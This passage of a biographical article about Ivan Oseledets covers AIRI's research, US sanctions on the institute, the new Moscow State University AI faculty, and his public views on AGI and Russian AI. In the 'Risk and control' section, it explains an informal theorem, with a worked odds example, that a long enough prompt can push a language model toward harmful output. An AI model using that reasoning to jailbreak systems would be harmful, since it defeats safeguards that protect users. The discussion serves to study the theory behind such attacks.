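By this definition, a hospital assistant that doctors use and reviewers accept counts as progress in applied AGI, even though it can do nothing outside medicine. The definition is therefore more useful for choosing projects than for measuring how close AIRI is to general intelligence. It also suits an institute whose main partner is a bank with products to improve. Oseledets still kept the larger ambition, writing in the same report that AIRI and its partners were "bringing AGI closer".

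Some of AIRI's most visible work in 2024 had no obvious customer. For example, Yury Kuratov, Aydar Bulatov and colleagues created BABILong, a test of how well language models reason about facts scattered through very long texts. On this test, most models effectively used only 10–20% of the text length their developers advertised.

### How linear is a transformer?

Oseledets also co-wrote one of AIRI's better-known papers on language models, *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear* (2024), which Anton Razzhigaev and colleagues presented at the ACL conference. A transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, processes text in a sequence of layers. At each layer, every word or word fragment is represented by a list of numbers called an embedding, and the layer computes new embeddings from the old ones using a nonlinear formula. The group found that, in the models it tested,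 a linear map could nevertheless predict the new embeddings almost perfectly.

To measure this, take the embeddings of many word fragments before a layer as the rows of a matrix X, and the embeddings after it as the rows of Y. Centre both matrices and scale them so that ‖X‖ = ‖Y‖ = 1. Then find the matrix A that brings XA as close as possible to Y. The score is

1 − ‖XA − Y‖²

and equals 1 if the layer acts on these embeddings as an exactly linear map. The group reported scores of about 0.99.

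Such a high score is less surprising given that a transformer layer adds a correction f(x) to its input x, so the output is x + f(x). If the correction is a tenth as long as the input and has no linear relation to it, copying the input, which is a linear operation, accounts for all but about 1% of the output's squared length. The score is then about 0.99 however complicated f is. When Razzhigaev and colleagues removed the copied input and measured only the correction, the scores fell, which they attributed to the corrections being small.

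According to AIRI's 2024 report, replacing 5–10% of a model's layers with linear maps had no significant effect on benchmark results. In a model with 32 layers, that means two or three. A linear map takes much less computation than a full layer, but the other 29 or 30 layers need as much as before, so the total reduction is modest. The experiment suggests that some layers do little that a matrix could not do. It does not show that a whole language model is close to linear, because small non-linear corrections can add up over many layers.

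### Tensors, watermarks and agents

His own group at AIRI has continued his work on tensors. According to the 2023 report, the method he and Gleb Ryzhakov developed for building a tensor train directly from a formula sped up calculations in cooperative game theory. It also gave a fast way to compute permanents. The permanent of a matrix has the same terms as its determinant, but with every sign positive, and it is needed to simulate one type of quantum computer that uses light.

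Another project used a tensor decomposition to reduce the memory needed to train language models. Adapting a large model to a new task normally means adjusting all its weights, which takes a lot of memory. SparseGrad, which Viktoriia Chekalina, Oseledets and colleagues presented in 2024, uses the SVD-based method behind the older Tucker format to find a change of coordinates in which only about 1% of a layer's entries matter. It trains only those entries. With the same memory, it did better than LoRA, a standard method that adds a low-rank correction to each weight matrix. The tests included LLaMA 2 7B, which has seven billion weights, but they do not show whether the advantage holds for much larger models. The results suggest that tensor methods may be more useful for training language models than for compressing finished ones.

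Oleg Rogov leads AIRI's group for trustworthy AI, officially called Reliable and Secure Intelligent Systems. With Mikhail Pautov, Oseledets and others, he developed a way for a company to prove that someone has stolen its model. A thief can steal a model without access to its weights by sending it many questions through its public interface and training a copy on the answers.

The defence is a set of trigger inputs that the owner keeps secret. If a suspect model gives the same answers to them as the original, and an independently trained model would not, the suspect is probably a copy. But a copy may not reproduce the original's behaviour on exactly those inputs, so the group created proxy models to stand in for possible copies and kept triggers that were very likely to get the same answer from the original and the proxies. The method works with any architecture and does not require retraining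 the model. AIRI calls it "guaranteed to be resistant" to the strongest attacks of this type, but the guarantee is probabilistic and depends on how well the triggers carry over from the proxies to a real stolen copy.

More recently AIRI has concentrated on AI agents. LongTails, which it presented in October 2026, formulates problems in mathematical optimisation, looks for solutions and proves the results in the proof-checking language Lean 4. By then it had worked through about 100 theorems, taking three to seven hours each on average, according to *Izvestia*'s *В РФ создали ИИ-агента для решения сложных математических задач* (2026). AIRI has also worked with Innopolis University and ITMO, a university in St Petersburg, to build a system that reads the literature on a given problem, runs experiments on cloud servers and drafts a paper.

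In November the institute released OCC-4B, a model with four billion parameters for assistants that talk to a user while operating other software. CNews, citing AIRI, reported that it beat Alibaba's Qwen3.5 model of the same size on ten specialised tests. It led by two to four points on general agent tasks and by 18.6 points on a memory test. The tests compared small models, which are cheap to run, and did not include the strongest systems available.

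### US sanctions

The United States imposed sanctions on AIRI on 23 August 2024, as part of a package against nearly 400 people and organisations. In *As Russia Feels Effects of Multilateral Sanctions Campaign, Treasury Takes Further Action*, the U.S. Treasury said it had designated AIRI under Executive Order 14024 for operating in the technology sector of the Russian economy. Its one-sentence explanation was that AIRI conducts research in AI and "has developed neural networks related to unmanned vehicles". The sanctions freeze any assets the institute has in the United States and generally forbid Americans to do business with it.

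The Treasury did not identify the neural networks or accuse AIRI of working for the military. Its annex headed "Russia's domestic war economy" has separate lists for technology and defence, and AIRI is in the technology list. AIRI's reports describe some work that fits the words "unmanned vehicles". Aleksandr Panov's laboratory used a real mobile robot to test a system that plans a path around moving obstacles, and Ilya Makarov's group improved the detection of objects in laser scans, with self-driving vehicles as one possible use. It is unknown whether the Treasury had these projects in mind.

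The same list includes the similarly named Russian Artificial Intelligence Research Institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences (RAIRI). The Treasury noted that one of RAIRI's leading researchers had given a presentation on robotic systems at a Russian military forum. That statement does not concern AIRI. Taiwan also lists AIRI among organisations subject to export restrictions, according to OpenSanctions.

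### The AI Alliance and Moscow State University

In 2024 Oseledets joined the science council of the AI Alliance Russia, an association of companies that develop and use AI. He was one of three Skoltech researchers on the council, including the mathematician Alexander Gasnikov. According to Skoltech, the selection criteria favoured supervisors whose students had published at the main AI conferences, and also included teaching and work on socially important projects. Oseledets has supervised 20 PhD candidates, according to his Startup Village biography.

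As dean of the AI faculty at Moscow State University, Oseledets can train students from the start of their degrees. The rector, Viktor Sadovnichy, created the faculty in 2025 with support from Volnoe Delo, the foundation of the industrialist Oleg Deripaska. It is unclear when Oseledets became dean, but he held the post by October 2026, when *Vedomosti* interviewed him.

The faculty admitted its first students in 2026. The university told the state news agency RIA Novosti that the faculty had received 2,547 applications, or 127 for each place (*Конкурс на факультет искусственного интеллекта МГУ составил 127 человек*, 2026), which implies only about 20 places. The ratio exaggerates the competition, because Russian applicants can apply to several universities at once and many will have had other first choices. Fifteen applicants had won or placed in academic olympiads, the national school competitions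 that Russian universities use to find strong students.

Oseledets told *Vedomosti* that he wants the faculty to produce people who can develop new methods. Students will learn programming alongside the fundamental subjects from the beginning, so that they see how theory helps solve practical problems. He also plans to bring them into research projects in their first years.

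## What he says in public about AI

### Artificial general intelligence

Oseledets has treated strong AI, a common Russian term for AGI, as an achievable goal since he took over AIRI. In the institute's report for 2023, he named "multimodal, multi-agent systems of AGI" as its main objective. His reasons for confidence were that technology had "reached the necessary level" and that AIRI had the strongest AI teams in Russia. Neither reason shows how far away AGI is, and the second is only about AIRI's standing within Russia. His examples of progress were multimodal but not multi-agent. They were models that produce images and video from text, and OmniFusion, which can hold a conversation about a picture.

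He was more cautious in a 2023 lecture, *Математика и ИИ* ("Mathematics and AI"). He told his audience to distinguish AI from AGI and said that much of what large language models do still needed explaining. For instance, a model shown a few examples can produce new ones that its training data did not contain. Models could more or less do school mathematics, but it was unclear whether they had learned or memorised it. Oseledets wanted mathematicians to find a set of axioms that would explain such behaviour.

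In his October 2026 interview with *Vedomosti*, two years after AIRI turned to "applied AGI", he still said that Russian mathematicians and physicists could build strong AI. His view of agents has changed more. In 2023 he presented multi-agent systems as a form AGI would take, while in 2026 he also recommended them for managing with less computing power.

### Risk and control

In the 2023 lecture, Oseledets showed a slide on alignment, the effort to make a model behave as its developers intend. It included an informal version of a theorem about the limits of alignment. If a language model has any chance at all of producing "bad" texts, someone can find a prompt after which it almost certainly produces one, and can estimate how long that prompt must be. It is unclear what Oseledets thinks about AI escaping human control, or whether he favours regulation or a pause in development.

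A simplified example shows why. Suppose a model writes like a harmless author 99.9% of the time and like a harmful one 0.1% of the time, and the prompt determines how likely it is to continue as each. The odds of the harmful author start at 1 to 999. If the harmful author is twice as likely as the harmless one to write each sentence of the prompt, each sentence doubles those odds. After ten sentences they are about even, and after twenty they are more than 1,000 to 1. If the harmful author were a thousand times rarer, an attacker would need only about ten more sentences.

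The argument assumes that the prompt keeps shifting the odds, which training might prevent. It also covers only the model, so a separate program that screens the output could still block the text. AIRI's medical assistant for SberHealth includes safety filters, according to AIRI's report for 2024. The theorem is about people misusing a model through its prompts, not about whether a model might pursue goals of its own. On the slide, Oseledets drew no conclusion about policy.

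### Children and AI

In an interview that RIA Novosti published on 9 June 2026 (*ИИ можно использовать с десяти лет, заявил профессор РАН*), Oseledets said children could start using AI at about ten. He linked that age to growing awareness, analytical thinking and the development of the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning and judgement. He also said that AI develops children's imagination in a certain way, and suggested that teachers work out how to use it for their benefit.

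He introduced the age of ten with "it seems to me", so it is best read as a personal opinion. The prefrontal cortex develops from infancy into a person's twenties, which gives no particular reason to start at ten. He did not say whether he meant supervised use in class or a child alone with a chatbot, and that difference could matter more than a year or two of age.

### Scientists and AI

In September 2026 Oseledets spoke at the International Youth Festival in Yekaterinburg. Anastasia Balabanova (2026), in *Самолеты и лекарства быстрее*, reported his forecast that large research groups would use AI to work on several subjects at once and become as productive as a huge institute was five years earlier. He said that a new aircraft or drug takes at least ten years to develop, and that AI could make development much faster by suggesting ideas, finding analogies and doing technical work.

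He did not expect it to replace scientists, who would still have to look for patterns and form hypotheses. He repeated this to *Vedomosti* in October and added that people must also understand the results. He suggested that AI agents could help with peer review too, for example by making a first selection of papers.

Suggesting ideas and forming hypotheses overlap, so the division of labour is less clear than it sounds. AIRI's agent LongTails already formulates problems as well as solving them. The ten-year estimates also include work that AI cannot simply speed up, such as drug trials, which have to follow patients long enough to see whether the treatment helps or harms them. His point about understanding is stronger, because somebody has to decide whether a result matters and what to do with it.

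### "Knowledge is unimportant"

On 15 September the news site Nakanune.RU ran a story headlined *Есть ИИ: декан МГУ объявил знания неважными* ("There's AI: Moscow State University dean declares knowledge unimportant"). According to its summary, Oseledets said at the festival that the mass use of AI had made knowledge unimportant.

The day before, the regional agency Tatar-inform had published a longer account, *Ученый Оселедец назвал главные навыки человека в эпоху искусственного интеллекта* (2026), citing the state news agency TASS. In it, Oseledets said he saw growing demand for common sense and for the ability to set tasks and ask the right questions. He said AI is good at going through options but struggles without some initial ideas. Beginners can now get results in ordinary language, so he advised them to start with practice and try making websites or apps, but he said anyone who wants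 to develop new methods or models needs more fundamental knowledge.

The headline therefore probably exaggerates his view, although his exact words are uncertain and he may have been blunter elsewhere at the festival. According to Tatar-inform, he said that people need less knowledge to start using AI but still need it to advance the field. He also valued the ability to find analogies quickly and recognise what works, both of which depend on already knowing a lot. His plan as dean to teach fundamental subjects from the first year also suggests that he considers knowledge important.

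### Why Russia should build its own models

Oseledets made his most detailed case for Russian AI in an interview that *Vedomosti* published in its partner section on 6 October 2026. He argued that Russia must have its own technology for creating models, because access to foreign ones "may disappear" and developers cannot advance a technology they do not know how to build.

US sanctions already forbid most American dealings with his institute, so he has reason to worry about access. The risk is greatest for models that run on a foreign company's servers, because the company can cut off access. A model with published weights keeps working on the user's own computers, and AIRI has relied on such models itself. It trained OmniFusion with two language models, Sber's GigaChat-7B and the French Mistral-7B, and used Mistral for the open-source version. But a country that depends on published models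 has no guarantee of getting the next one. The stronger part of his argument is therefore that a country needs people who know how to train models from scratch.

Oseledets believes that Russia has such people. He told *Vedomosti* that its strong tradition in mathematics and physics is turning towards AI, and that by his rough estimate the number of specialists has grown about tenfold since 2021. Elizaveta Yakovleva (2026) reported in *На Международном фестивале молодежи в Екатеринбурге обсудили возможности ИИ* that he had given the same figure at the festival, where he credited a government programme that began supporting AI centres in 2021. Tenfold growth in five years means an average of almost 60% a year. Some of the new specialists are presumably mathematicians and physicists who changed subject, as he did. Changing subject adds AI researchers faster than training new ones does, but it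 creates fewer new scientists than the figure suggests.

### The parity forecast

Oseledets said that China was about half a year behind the United States in language models and Russia a few months behind China. According to the introduction to the *Vedomosti* interview, he also forecast that Russia could catch up with China by the end of 2027. If China were still about half a year behind the United States at that point, Russia would be too.

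Closing a gap of a few months is harder than it may seem, because Chinese developers will keep advancing. The interview took place about 15 months before the end of 2027. If the gap was three months, Russian developers would have to make 18 months' worth of progress in that time, which is 20% faster than their Chinese competitors. If it was six months, they would have to be 40% faster. They also have limited access to computing power, as he acknowledges.

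The forecast also does not define parity. A Russian model might match the best Chinese one at answering questions in Russian but still be far behind at programming. A fair test would give the strongest models from both countries the same varied tasks, including some outside their developers' own benchmarks, and repeat the comparison at the end of 2027.

Oseledets also placed Russia among the leaders in practical uses of AI and pointed to AI's widespread adoption in medicine. One of AIRI's methods for judging how certain a model is became part of a diagnostic system in Moscow clinics, according to the institute's report for 2023. This shows that some Russian clinics use AI, but not how Russia compares with other countries.

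### Doing more with less computing power

When asked where Russian researchers could compete with the leading laboratories, he answered "in all" areas, but singled out mathematical methods and ways to make neural networks more efficient, such as faster computation, compression and more compact architectures. He told *Vedomosti* that many tasks do not need a huge model and that models of a given size keep improving. He therefore recommends small models and systems that divide a task among several agents.

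AIRI's results offer some support. OmniFusion matched or beat the open model LLaVA on ten benchmarks, although its language model had seven billion parameters and LLaVA's had 13 billion. In chemistry, AIRI researchers needed 50 times less data to train networks that find stable shapes of molecules, because they ran computationally intensive quantum calculations only for selected shapes.

More general methods have saved less. Oseledets's group developed FewBit, which reduces the memory needed to train a network. Training requires storing intermediate values that are later used to calculate changes to the network's weights, and FewBit stores a coarser version of them. AIRI reported that this saved 5–10% of the memory without loss of accuracy. A saving of that size is useful, but it would not make up for a large difference in the number of chips.

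Better mathematics could in principle achieve much more. In his 2023 lecture, Oseledets discussed Dmitry Yarotsky's 2017 proof that a common type of deep network can approximate the function y = x² with an error that falls exponentially with the number of parameters. Each extra level of depth in Yarotsky's construction divides the error by four, so ten levels reduce it by a factor of about a million. Similar results hold for many other functions, including solutions of differential equations.

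Oseledets then told his audience that this is never confirmed in practice, because standard training methods do not find these very accurate networks. A method that found them could save a great deal of computing power, at least in scientific calculations. Nobody knows whether language models have similar room for improvement. Tensor methods, his speciality, have had mixed results there.

Even a large gain in efficiency might not help Russia catch up. AIRI publishes its methods at international conferences, as its definition of applied AGI requires, so Chinese and American laboratories can use them too, and on more chips. Russia would gain an advantage only if its developers applied the methods sooner, or if the methods helped small models much more than large ones. Smaller systems can still be worth building, because a hospital or factory may care more about cost and keeping its data on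 its own computers than about having the world's best model.

Mistakes can build up in multi-agent systems. If each of six stages is right 95% of the time and no later stage corrects an earlier error, the whole chain is right only about 74% of the time. A good system therefore needs agents that check each other's work, which uses some of the computing power that the small models saved.

### CADENA and OCC-RAG

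When the interviewer asked for measurable results, Oseledets gave two examples. One was CADENA, which two AIRI teams developed with SberAI. It turns a scan of a machine part into an editable model for computer-aided design, working one operation at a time and comparing the result with the shape of the part before choosing the next operation. He said CADENA scored 91% for reconstructing the volume of parts on BenchCAD, a specialised test, against 71% for leading foreign models and 75% for specialised systems.

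He did not define the score. Researchers commonly divide the volume the two shapes share by the total volume they cover together. If BenchCAD uses this measure, a perfect copy of a cube would score 91% if it were shifted sideways by about 5% of its width, and 71% if it were shifted by 17%. That difference would matter to an engineer. CADENA's 16-point lead over the specialised systems is the fairer comparison, because general models must do many other things as well. The score also does not measure how easy the finished model is to edit, although editing is the reason for making one.

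OCC-RAG is a family of small language models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, that answer questions from a text supplied by the user or a search program. Oseledets said they can combine several facts and decline to answer when the text does not contain enough information. He also said they performed as well as models two to six times larger, and did better than Alibaba's Qwen on ConFiQA, a test of whether answers stay faithful to the supplied text.

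This task suits small models because the input contains the facts, so the models do not have to store them in their weights. Six times 1.7 billion is only about ten billion parameters, so the comparison was with other fairly small models. Oseledets noted that the comparison applied to "certain tasks and specific tests". Both examples support his claim that a small, specialised system can be very good at one job, but they are weak evidence for the parity forecast, which concerns the general models that cost the most to train.

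AIRI has continued in the same direction. Its agent model OCC-4B, which CNews reported on in November, can write out its reasoning first or skip that step. AIRI recommends skipping it by default because that is faster, and including it for complicated tasks with many steps.

### Sanctions and international science

Oseledets told *Vedomosti* that Russian science was not isolated, but that sanctions "contradict the ideals of science" and often hinder work. He said this was why not all foreign colleagues support sanctions. He thought Russian researchers should keep publishing and talking to colleagues abroad, and should organise their own events and invite foreigners when they cannot attend events elsewhere. He mentioned NTIRE 2026, an international image and video processing competition. Researchers from AIRI and the Kharkevich Institute in Moscow helped organise its contest on predicting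 where viewers will look in a video.

AIRI's papers at NeurIPS and other major conferences support his claim that contact continues, but by 2026 Skoltech had no agreements left with Western institutions. Oseledets's answer did not mention Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the reason for most of the sanctions, or address the argument that AI research can help an army. So his appeal to the ideals of science will mainly persuade people who already think governments should leave research out of such conflicts.

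He was also calm about researchers leaving Russia, saying that some people go and that this "has always been so". In his foreword to AIRI's report for 2024, he had written that many of the institute's staff had come to Russia from abroad to join it. He gave no number, so these arrivals cannot be compared with the departures from Skoltech and elsewhere.
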